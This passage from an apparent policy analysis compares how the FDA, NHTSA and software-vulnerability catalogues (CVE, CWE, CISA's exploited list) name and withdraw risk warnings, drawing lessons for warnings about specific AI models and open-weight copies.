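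Critics of the extension can argue that "JAK inhibitor" is too broad a category, because the drugs block the four JAK enzymes to different degrees. Upadacitinib acts mainly on one of them, while tofacitinib acts strongly on at least two. If tofacitinib's harm comes from an action that upadacitinib lacks, the warning on upadacitinib is wrong. Specialists had not settled the matter by 2026, when the review *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events: Class effect or molecule-specific risk?* appeared.

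The results are also hard to apply to other patients. *Long-Term Cardiovascular, Thromboembolic, and Malignancy Safety of Janus Kinase (JAK) Inhibitors*, another 2026 review, treats this and the extension to other drugs as the trial's main limitations. A healthy 30-year-old has a much lower baseline risk of a heart attack, so the same hazard ratio would mean far fewer extra events. Data from ordinary practice look more reassuring but are limited. *Cancer Risk in IBD Patients Treated with JAK Inhibitors* cites a cohort of 10,504 arthritis patients with no significant difference in cancers between tofacitinib and TNF blockers. The average follow-up was under a year, and most cancers take longer to appear.

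I think the extension was still reasonable given what the FDA knew.

A warning confined to tofacitinib would have steered patients towards two drugs whose long-term risks nobody had measured. It would also have rewarded Pfizer's competitors for not running such a trial. The European Medicines Agency also extended its warning to the class, including a fourth drug, filgotinib. But a class-wide warning is less precise, and if upadacitinib is safer than tofacitinib, some patients have had to try a TNF blocker first for no benefit.

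### Rosiglitazone and pioglitazone

Two diabetes drugs, rosiglitazone (Avandia) and pioglitazone (Actos), improve the body's response to insulin by activating the same receptor. Both can cause fluid retention, and in August 2007 the FDA put a boxed warning about heart failure on both, but it did not give them the same warning about heart attacks.

That year Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone with 27,847 participants and found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (confidence interval 3% to 98%). Many of the results were unpublished and came from a trial registry, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. A 2004 legal settlement over a different drug had required the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, to publish its trial results, so compulsory disclosure helped expose the problem. But the finding was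 fragile because none of the trials was designed to assess heart risk, and the increase lost its statistical significance under other methods of analysis, as *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* points out. The FDA still added a boxed warning about reduced blood flow to the heart, but only for rosiglitazone.

Pioglitazone did not get the same warning because it had evidence of its own. A trial called PROactive had compared it with placebo in 5,238 patients at high risk of cardiovascular disease and raised no similar concern. Researchers later compared it directly with rosiglitazone using the records of elderly patients. There were 2.85 deaths per 100 patients treated for a year on rosiglitazone and 2.40 on pioglitazone, according to EBSCO's *Rosiglitazone Associated with Increased Stroke, Heart Failure, and Death Compared to Pioglitazone*. Strokes and heart failure were also more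 common on rosiglitazone, but the rate of heart attacks, the original concern, did not differ significantly. Because doctors had chosen each patient's drug, the two groups may also have differed in ways the records did not capture.

From September 2010, the FDA allowed new patients to take rosiglitazone only if other drugs had failed to control their diabetes and they were unable to take pioglitazone, according to the Endocrine Society's *Statement to Membership on FDA Avandia Ruling* (2010). Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, conceded that the evidence of harm was "not robust or consistent", Cardiovascular Business reported in *Avandia stays in U.S. market with restrictions; EU seeks to shelve*. But most patients had an alternative without the same warning signs, so the restriction did them little harm even if the suspicion was mistaken. The FDA also stopped TIDE, a trial designed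 to compare the heart safety of the two drugs, The Hospitalist reported. Stopping the trial removed the best chance of finding out whether they differed.

The suspicion then weakened. In an earlier trial, RECORD, 4,447 patients had taken either rosiglitazone with another drug or a standard combination. After five and a half years, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular death or hospital admission was 0.99. In 2010 the FDA had declined to rely on this result, partly because doctors and patients knew which drugs each patient was taking. A fresh review of the patients' records agreed with the original findings. According to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2014), the agency announced in 2013 that the data "do not confirm the signal" from 2007. It removed the prescribing restrictions that year and ended the remaining requirements two years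 later (FDA, 2015). RECORD was too small to settle whether rosiglitazone affects the risk of heart attack, for which the hazard ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63.

In 2011 the FDA also warned that using pioglitazone for more than a year might raise the risk of bladder cancer. After a warning about one drug, patients tend to switch to its closest substitute, which may have a different hazard that nobody was looking for.

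The FDA was fairly consistent across the two cases, assuming that drugs with the same mechanism shared a risk until it had evidence about the individual drug. Baricitinib and upadacitinib had no large safety trial to weigh against tofacitinib's, whereas pioglitazone had the PROactive trial.

### Did the antidepressant warnings do harm?

In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. A year later it required a boxed warning on every antidepressant, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults. The evidence came from short placebo-controlled trials. Experts at Columbia University reclassified the reported incidents without knowing which patients had received the drug. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) report in *Duty to Warn* that across 23 trials, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 71% higher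 on antidepressants (confidence interval 14% to 177%). Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The pooled result was statistically significant, although the Cato Institute (2026) described the data as inconclusive and not statistically significant.

The best-known study of what followed is *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014). It used records from 11 US health plans for 2000–2010, covering about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults, and compared what happened after the warnings with a projection of the earlier trend. In the second year, antidepressant use was 31% below the projection among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. Poisonings with psychotropic drugs (those that act on the mind, such as tranquillisers), used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% above the projection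 among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults, while suicides did not change. The increases in poisonings were based on small numbers, about 77 extra cases among 2.5 million young people.

The fall in prescriptions is convincing because it was large and sudden, but the rise in suicide attempts is much less certain. Lu and colleagues cited a validation study in which about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts, but two researchers from that study replied that poisonings were a poor measure of suicide attempts, as Spielmans and colleagues noted. The critic Mark Olfson argued that unintentional poisonings from stimulants had risen for other reasons (PsychiatryOnline, 2014).

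Some of Lu and colleagues' figures also fit poorly with the idea that lost treatment caused the attempts. Antidepressant use fell most among adolescent girls, by 35%, yet their poisonings barely changed, while boys' use fell by 26% and their poisonings doubled. When the researchers counted poisonings with any drug, the increase among young adults disappeared.

*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review, concluded against the warnings. Of 34 studies, 11 met its standards for research design. Several found less mental health care after the warnings, followed by more poisonings and suicide deaths. The FDA had wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely, but the one study that measured monitoring found no increase. Stephen Soumerai worked on both this review and the 2014 study, so the two are not fully independent.

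Long-run trends don't settle the dispute, because each side can cite one and many other things changed at the same time. The Cato Institute notes that the suicide rate among children aged 10 to 14 has tripled since the years just before the boxed warning. Spielmans and colleagues reply that youth suicides rose in more recent years while prescriptions were also rising.

Regulators and doctors still disagree about antidepressants and suicide risk. On 15 October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced that the leaflets patients receive with antidepressants would carry a new boxed warning about suicidal thoughts. MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026) also tells patients not to stop their medicine without speaking to a professional. Six days later Pies argued in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (2026) that the drugs protect adults overall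 and do not increase completed suicides among young people.

The evidence on spillover is firmer. The US warnings never targeted adults aged 30 to 64, but antidepressant use in that group fell 14.5% below the projection. Lu and colleagues cited three earlier studies that found no offsetting rise in alternatives such as psychotherapy among young people. Many people seem to have gone without treatment, whereas the table of ten invented products at the start was based on the assumption that users of a hazardous product would move to a rival.

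These effects may fade. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that changes in the Netherlands and Britain were temporary and differed from drug to drug, and that use of the main type of antidepressant still doubled between 2000 and 2010. In all these studies, heavy news coverage accompanied the warnings, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the label.

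### How the FDA withdraws a warning

| Warning | How long it stood | What led to its removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictions on rosiglitazone | 2010–2013, with some requirements until 2015 | A fresh review of an existing trial |
| Boxed warning on menopausal hormone therapy | 2003–2025 | A literature review, an expert panel and public comments |
| Suicidality warning on Saxenda | 2014–2026 | An analysis of 91 trials and a large cohort study |
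| Suicidality warning on Wegovy | 2021–2026 | The same |
| Suicidality warning on Zepbound | 2023–2026 | The same |

The hormone warning followed a study of more than 26,000 women that linked hormone pills to strokes, blood clots and breast cancer. After the first findings appeared in 2002, prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The FDA then put boxed warnings on all estrogen drugs, including vaginal creams that release little hormone into the blood. In the 1990s, more than one in four US women had taken estrogen. In 2020, about 2 million of the roughly 41 million women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription for hormone therapy. The boxed warnings can't explain all of this decline, since prescriptions were already falling when the FDA added them.

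In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning on hormone therapy for menopause. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause* that a warning about endometrial cancer would stay on estrogen-only products. Twenty-nine companies had submitted label changes by the time the FDA approved the first six revised labels.

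Some doctors who follow the field worried that the process was flawed, according to *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025). Cancer specialists also stressed that women who have had breast cancer should still avoid hormone therapy that acts on the whole body, Consultant360 reported. The old warning was too broad, but its removal could also lead a woman to conclude wrongly that hormone therapy is safe for everyone.

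When the FDA approved the GLP-1 drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound for weight loss, it gave them a warning about suicidal thoughts because of reports about older weight-loss medicines. Many of those medicines worked differently from GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The FDA had defined the class by what the drugs were for, so GLP-1 drugs for diabetes carried no such warning. Semaglutide therefore had the warning when Novo Nordisk sold it as Wegovy for weight loss, but not when the company sold it as Ozempic for diabetes.

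In July 2023 the FDA began to investigate reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs. Its first review found no link, but there were too few cases to be sure. It then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increased risk. It also compared self-harm among 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase. On 13 January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the manufacturers to remove the warning. This is a better model for withdrawing a warning than the hormone decision, because the agency tested the specific claim on the specific drugs and published the numbers.

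### How far the comparison with AI goes

A tofacitinib tablet contains the same molecule today as it did in 2014, so a trial could run for more than six years and still produce a warning that applied to the product in pharmacies. By contrast, Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview after two months. A warning about an AI model has to rest on much faster tests and, like a vehicle recall, specify the version.

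The UK AI Security Institute's quick evaluation of GPT-5.5 showed that such tests exist. The FDA had to infer the risks of baricitinib from its mechanism because a proper trial would have taken years. But an AI evaluator with access to a rival model can often give it the same test.

Mechanism is also a poorer guide to risk in AI than in drugs. Chemists can measure which enzymes a drug blocks before any patient takes it. Most advanced language models share a basic design, including many that are very bad at hacking, so the design doesn't identify the dangerous ones. It would be better to define the class by measured capability. A class defined by purpose, such as "AI tools for cybersecurity", could repeat the GLP-1 mistake by covering harmless products and missing a general-purpose model that can break into networks.

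The agencies' powers differ too. The FDA could order Pfizer to run a trial and change its label, whereas OSFI supervises banks and has no such power over Anthropic.

The antidepressant case is most relevant to organisations that use AI to defend their own systems. Cal-CSIC suggested that public bodies use advanced models to find flaws in their own code. If a warning made those models sound too dangerous to use, some might leave the flaws for an attacker to find, just as some patients seem to have stopped one treatment without starting another.

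## Vehicle recalls: names tied to a model, a part or a software version

A US car owner who receives a recall notice can usually have the hazard removed free of charge, whereas a patient who reads a boxed warning still has to decide with a doctor whether the drug is worth the risk. The car owner only needs to know whether their car is affected, so an exact name is more useful in a recall than in the Mythos warnings, where most banks had no product to return.

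### From a complaint to a repair

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, oversees vehicle recalls, which manufacturers carry out. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. Ordinary wear on one car's brake pads is not a safety defect.

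Most recalls begin when a manufacturer finds a defect and reports it. Others begin with complaints from owners. NHTSA's staff compare the number and severity of complaints with the number of vehicles built and their years on the road. If they see a trend, they open an investigation and ask the manufacturer for its records of crashes, warranty claims and part sales. They generally finish within a year, because they find no reason to continue or the manufacturer agrees to a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, but the manufacturer can challenge the order in court, where the agency has to prove that the defect exists and affects safety.

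Within 60 days of notifying NHTSA, the manufacturer must write to every registered owner it can reasonably trace, even if no repair is ready. It must offer a repair, a replacement or a refund. Owners can also check for recalls by entering their vehicle identification number (VIN), a code unique to each vehicle, on NHTSA's website. The manufacturer reports each quarter how many vehicles it has fixed, and NHTSA can open a "recall query" if it suspects that the remedy is inadequate.

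Many owners never get the repair. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87% for vehicles up to three years old, whose owners still visit dealers regularly. Older cars change hands, so recall letters go to the wrong address. One manufacturer found that around 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its notices.

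Many owners who received letters about defective Takata airbags thought the bag might fail to inflate, when it could actually explode and throw metal fragments into the cabin. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times as many repairs as manufacturers' letters alone, which NHTSA attributes to owners' trust in the sender. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and its recall reached a 99.9% completion rate.

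### Takata: one part in 19 manufacturers' cars

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators with a propellant that breaks down after years of heat and humidity. The damaged propellant burns too quickly and can burst the metal inflator. The affected models ranged from the Honda Civic to the Ferrari 458. NHTSA counts about 67 million recalled airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, 28 confirmed deaths in the United States and at least 400 alleged injuries.

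The name "Takata" was useful to manufacturers, who knew which parts they had bought, but few drivers know who made their airbags. NHTSA therefore published a list of recalled vehicles by make, model and year. The agency warned that the list couldn't confirm whether a particular car was affected and told owners to check the VIN.

At first, the recalls covered only hot, humid areas. Automotive Fleet's *Defective Takata Airbag Inflators Spur 8 Recalls* reported that NHTSA supported them on the basis of what it called limited data, with reports of six ruptures, all in Florida and Puerto Rico. In April 2015 a spokesman still saw no need to extend the passenger-side recalls beyond humid regions. *NHTSA's Latest Takata Recall Is the Largest Ever* reported that the agency soon reversed its position. On 19 May Takata acknowledged the defect, which brought the total to nearly 34 million vehicles, according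 to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015). A year later the U.S. Department of Transportation (2016) announced a recall of another 35–40 million inflators, in phases through 2019.

NHTSA set the order of the phases by the age of the car and the climate where it was driven, because there weren't enough replacement parts to fix every car at once. Under the 2016 schedule, a 2010 car was due for recall in May 2016 in Florida, at the end of 2017 in Ohio and at the end of 2018 in Minnesota. This put the most dangerous cars first, which a warning by brand could not have done.

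It also left a gap in the VIN search, which showed only recalls that manufacturers had already filed. The Minnesota owner could have searched in 2017 and found nothing, even though NHTSA already knew that the inflator would eventually become dangerous. Some manufacturers also fitted new copies of the same Takata part as a stopgap, since a new one was less likely to explode than an old one. Those cars later needed a second repair.

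### Autopilot: 98.8% complete, but did it work?

Unlike an inflator, which a mechanic must replace, Tesla's software can be updated remotely. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every US model with any version of Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

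NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes in the update. Tesla made the alerts larger on two models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and applied stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs away from highways. It suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also let drivers choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever instead of two. With that setting on, accidentally overriding the steering would also switch off cruise control, so the car would slow noticeably and the driver would realise Autopilot was no longer steering.

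The recall had a very high completion rate. Tesla had updated 89.7% of the cars by the first quarterly report and 98.8% by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The completion rate measures only how many cars received the remedy.

NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024 after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, six involved a loss of grip on the road, and five followed an accidental steering override, which the single-pull setting was meant to reduce. Owners of existing cars had to turn that setting on in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. When the testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software.

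Some crashes would be expected among two million cars even if the update had prevented many others, so these 20 don't prove that it failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which would allow a comparison of crash rates. Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks, so two cars could both count as repaired and still behave differently, depending on when each had last received software.

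Other software remedies have satisfied the agency. In June 2026, after a remote fix, it closed an investigation into a loss of power steering in about 376,000 Teslas, Quartz (2026) reported. That fix was easier to judge than the Autopilot remedy because it addressed a fault in the car and did not have to change how people behaved.

### Driver assistance and driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that still requires supervision. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Some of the cars had entered junctions on a red light. In April 2026 the agency ended a separate investigation into a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla with a phone. It had found about 100 crashes, mostly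 with minor property damage and none with injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a more unusual case because its recall had no owners to notify. NHTSA opened its file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in October 2025 after media reports. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall.

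Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. It owned all the affected vehicles and had already updated every one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so nobody outside the company had to do anything. The recall was still useful because it put on record what the defect was and that every affected car had the fix.

The NTSB, the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further school-bus incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. Closer attention may explain why more incidents came to light, but a complete fix should have left few to find. Without the recall, it would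 have been much harder to tell whether the remedy had failed or a new problem had appeared.

Waymo's recall didn't require its rivals to show that their cars stop for school buses. NHTSA has taken up other hazards near schools one company at a time. In January it opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school (NHTSA, 2026). In October it began reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones and gave three links to videos as evidence (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). It is also auditing how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

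### Why the crash counts make a poor league table

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required named companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated systems. The order covers driverless technology and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. A company must report a serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

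NHTSA publishes the reports with each company's name, and readers can easily turn them into a ranking. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they have or how far these travel, so the counts are not adjusted for either. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically will also report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. An invented example with two manufacturers shows how much this can matter:

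| | Maker A | Maker B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miles driven with the system on | 500 million | 50 million |
| Crashes serious enough to report | 100 | 20 |
| Crashes the maker learns of and reports | 95 | 6 |
| Reports per 10 million miles | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Actual crashes per 10 million miles | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Maker A has almost 16 times as many reports as Maker B, although its system crashes half as often per mile. Dividing by mileage narrows the gap but still ranks A as worse, because B never hears about most of its crashes. A fair ranking would also need an estimate of how many crashes each company misses, which is much harder to obtain than mileage.

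The ranking also gives companies a reason to collect less data. A company must report a crash once it has notice of it, even with unverified details, but it doesn't have to look for more information. Better sensors therefore make its public record look worse. Confidential reporting in aviation reduces this problem by keeping names out of public view.

The reports are more useful to NHTSA itself. The agency learned through this order of most of the 20 crashes that led it to question the Autopilot remedy. Its investigators can treat a report as a reason to ask questions, and they have the power to demand the missing mileage data.

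NHTSA's 2025 amendments, in force since 16 June that year, reduced the paperwork:

- Companies have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report less severe driverless crashes monthly.
- A minor driverless crash generally counts only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, with exceptions such as crashes that involve no other vehicle.
- Usually only one company has to report each crash.
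- Companies no longer file monthly reports when they have no crashes to declare, or updates when they have learned nothing new.

These changes make it risky to compare counts from before and after June 2025. A fall could simply reflect the narrower rules.

Companies may still ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objected that such redactions can hide critical details. Redacting the version is particularly serious because the public can learn that a 2024 Tesla crashed but not whether it was running software that Tesla has since replaced. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) could identify the system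 only as Autopilot or FSD, presumably because of such redactions.

### When buyers blame other brands

Recalls name specific vehicles, but buyers may still become wary of others. The best-known evidence comes from Volkswagen, which admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars had software to cheat emissions tests. Rüdiger Bachmann, Gabriel Ehrlich and colleagues, in *Firms and Collective Reputation* (2023), estimated that the scandal reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion. They attributed the loss mainly to damage to German carmakers' shared reputation. Some buyers also turned away from diesel. Others switched from Volkswagen to its German rivals, offsetting part of the loss.

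The scandal involved deliberate cheating, so an ordinary recall may do less damage to rivals. Abhishek Borah and Gerard Tellis studied recalls directly in *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* (2016), using online comments about 48 car models from four brands. Complaints about one model led to more complaints about other models of the same brand and similar models from competitors. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country.

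In both studies, people seem to have generalised by nationality, which is a poor guide to mechanical risk. Takata's inflators were in Japanese, American and German cars. An agency that names one product can't stop readers from deciding for themselves which others share the risk, but it can tell them which other products it has checked.

### Updating a hosted model, recalling a downloaded one

Much like Waymo, a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers controls every copy and can replace them all within hours, so a warning about a particular version may be out of date before most people read it. Publishing the version number and the date of the fix would still be useful, because outsiders could then test whether the new version had solved the problem. The Autopilot and Waymo recalls suggest that fixes need checking even when every copy has the update.

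No registry records who has downloaded an open-weight model, and copies have no equivalent of a vehicle identification number. Other developers can modify a model, rename it and build it into their products, much as carmakers installed Takata's airbag inflators, but there are no supplier's sales records for tracing the copies. A warning would have to list the original model and as many known descendants as possible, much as software security teams list affected versions.

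Even a perfect list would help only people who want the repair. Most car owners have no reason to keep an airbag that might explode, but a criminal who downloaded an AI model because it helps with hacking has good reason to keep the old version.

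## Software vulnerabilities: separate records for products and for kinds of flaw

Software security keeps separate records for affected products and for kinds of flaw. A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record gives one flaw a number and lists the product versions that contain it, much as a vehicle recall notice tells owners which cars to bring in. That list is of little use to other developers who want to know whether their own products could have a similar flaw. A Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) entry helps them by describing a kind of mistake, such as SQL injection, in which a program treats text typed by a stranger as a command to its database.

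MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, runs both catalogues with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026), the CVE list began in 1999 with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000. The CWE list has fewer than 1,000 weaknesses, because programmers keep making the same mistakes in new products. CISA publishes two kinds of warning that build on the catalogues.

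| Document | What it identifies | Main reader | What the reader should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE record | One flaw in listed versions of a product | Anyone who runs the product | Check the version and follow the maker's advice |
| CWE entry | A kind of mistake | Programmers | Avoid the mistake |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) listing | A CVE that attackers have already used | US federal agencies | Fix it by a set date |
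| Secure by Design alert | A kind of mistake | Executives of software companies | Review their code and remove the cause |

### Log4Shell, from a private email to a long clean-up

Log4j is a free library that Java programmers use to record what their software does. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintain it. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, of Alibaba's cloud security team, privately told Apache about a flaw later named Log4Shell. An attacker only had to make a program log a certain string of text, for instance by typing it into a chat box. Log4j would then fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

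Chen's email began a coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker and keeps it secret while the maker prepares a fix. Two days later, Apache reserved the number CVE-2021-44228. It could do this itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), one of several hundred organisations that may issue numbers for flaws in their own field. Most large software companies are also CNAs. The flaw stayed secret for about two weeks, until working attack code appeared online on 9 December. Apache published the record and a fixed version, 2.15.0, within a day or so.

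Log4Shell received the maximum severity score of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage an attacker could do. It scored 3.9 for ease, since an attacker could reach it over the internet without a password or any help from a user. It scored 6.0 for damage, since the attacker could take full control. The formula adds the two numbers and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if an attack can spread beyond the vulnerable program, as it could with Log4Shell. The result was 10.7, which is capped at 10.

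CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 10 December and gave federal agencies until 24 December to deal with it. By then the first fix had proved incomplete. Apache issued a second number, CVE-2021-45046, for the remaining flaw and gave it a score of only 3.7. Within days researchers found that attackers could do far more with it than Apache had thought, and the score rose to 9.0. Security teams that had given the second flaw the lowest priority because of its first score had to rank it again.

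A CVE record stays public and nobody closes it, and each organisation decides for itself when it has finished fixing the flaw. That was hard to judge with Log4j, because thousands of products contained the library and many owners had never heard of it. In 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### Deadlines for agencies, requests to software makers

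Attackers use only about 1.4% of the flaws that have CVE numbers, according to a figure from the security company VulnCheck reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). CISA's list of exploited flaws, which it started in 2021, identifies them. A high severity score doesn't, because it measures what an attacker could do, not whether anyone is doing it. A typical entry on CISA's list, "Linux Kernel Improper Authentication Vulnerability", gives both the product and the kind of flaw (*US CERT Current Activity*, Cal Poly, 2026).

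The directive that created the list required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In June 2026 CISA replaced it. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the urgency of each repair on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system from the internet?
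- Is the flaw on the exploited list?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

Depending on the answers, an agency has between 3 and 60 days to repair the flaw, or can wait for the system's next major upgrade. In some cases it must also check whether someone broke in before the repair, according to Inside Privacy. Paubox reports that agencies have 180 days to comply in full, which gives them until 7 December 2026. The deadlines apply to private companies only if a government contract imposes them.

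The list also brings old records back into use. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reported that CISA added six flaws, two of them from 2015, on 26 August 2026. Records that had been of little interest for eleven years now described a current danger. This was possible only because the old records kept the same numbers and still listed the affected versions.

Secure by Design alerts set no deadlines. In March 2024, after criminals had used SQL injection to steal data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, CISA and the FBI asked software executives to order a formal review of their code. They recommended writing database queries so that commands stay separate from whatever a user types, which removes the cause of the flaw. They also suggested that customers ask suppliers whether they had done such a review. An alert two months later, on flaws that let attackers read files outside the intended folder,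 cited two recent CVEs as examples and noted that 55 flaws of this kind were on the exploited list.

The alert also applied to companies that had never had a reported SQL injection flaw and so would have had no reason to read the MOVEit record. It is doubtful that many companies acted on it. SQL injection rose from third in 2024 to second in 2025 in MITRE's annual ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses, but the ranking includes flaws in code written long before the alert, so it would be slow to show any improvement.

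### Does naming a vendor speed up the repair?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on disclosure. It uses records of flaws from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the security site SecurityFocus to model how disclosure affects patching. Once a flaw was public, a vendor's chance of releasing a patch rose to nearly two and a half times its earlier level. If a vendor had a 1% chance of patching on any given day before disclosure, the typical wait would fall from about 69 days to 27.

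Disclosure was not random, though. A finder may publish because a vendor is ignoring the problem, or hold back because a patch is nearly ready, and a statistical model can only partly correct for this. The data are also more than twenty years old. The direction of the effect is still easy to believe, since publication informs attackers and gives customers a reason to complain.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal collected reports of flaws from newspapers and CERT/CC, and compared each vendor's share price with the price expected from movements in the wider market. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their value on average. They lost more if the flaw was severe or if no patch was available when the news came out, so a vendor that expected publication had a reason to get the patch ready first.

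That penalty has probably shrunk for ordinary flaws. Telang and Wattal studied flaws that journalists or CERT/CC had thought worth reporting, whereas in 2026 more than 300 CVE records appeared per day on average. Investors can't react to each of them, and a vendor may have none only because nobody has examined its product.

In a 2024 report covering more than a million organisations, the security-rating company Bitsight found a median repair time of 174 days for flaws on the exploited list and 621 days for others. CISA reported a much smaller difference in 2023, of nine days on average and 36 for internet-facing systems, so the size of the difference depends heavily on whose systems are sampled and how repair time is measured. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the list, because flaws under attack also get more news coverage and more urgent advice from vendors.

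Bitsight's comparison between types of organisation is more informative. Federal agencies, which the deadlines bind, were 56% more likely to meet them than other organisations. This comparison is about as close to an experiment as this field has, because the deadlines apply to only some readers of the same list, though the agencies might also be better at patching in general. Even so, organisations of all kinds missed the deadlines for most listed flaws. Patching may be getting worse. According to Tenable, Verizon's 2026 breach report found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of flaws in 2025 than the 38% they had fixed a year earlier.

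### Silent patches and self-written records

If publicizing a flaw would harm a vendor, the vendor may prefer to fix it without mentioning it. In October 2025, attackers were exploiting a flaw in FortiWeb, a website-protection product from the security company Fortinet. Fortinet released a fixed version late that month but did not publish a CVE record until mid-November, so for more than two weeks customers could have installed the update but had no reason to hurry.

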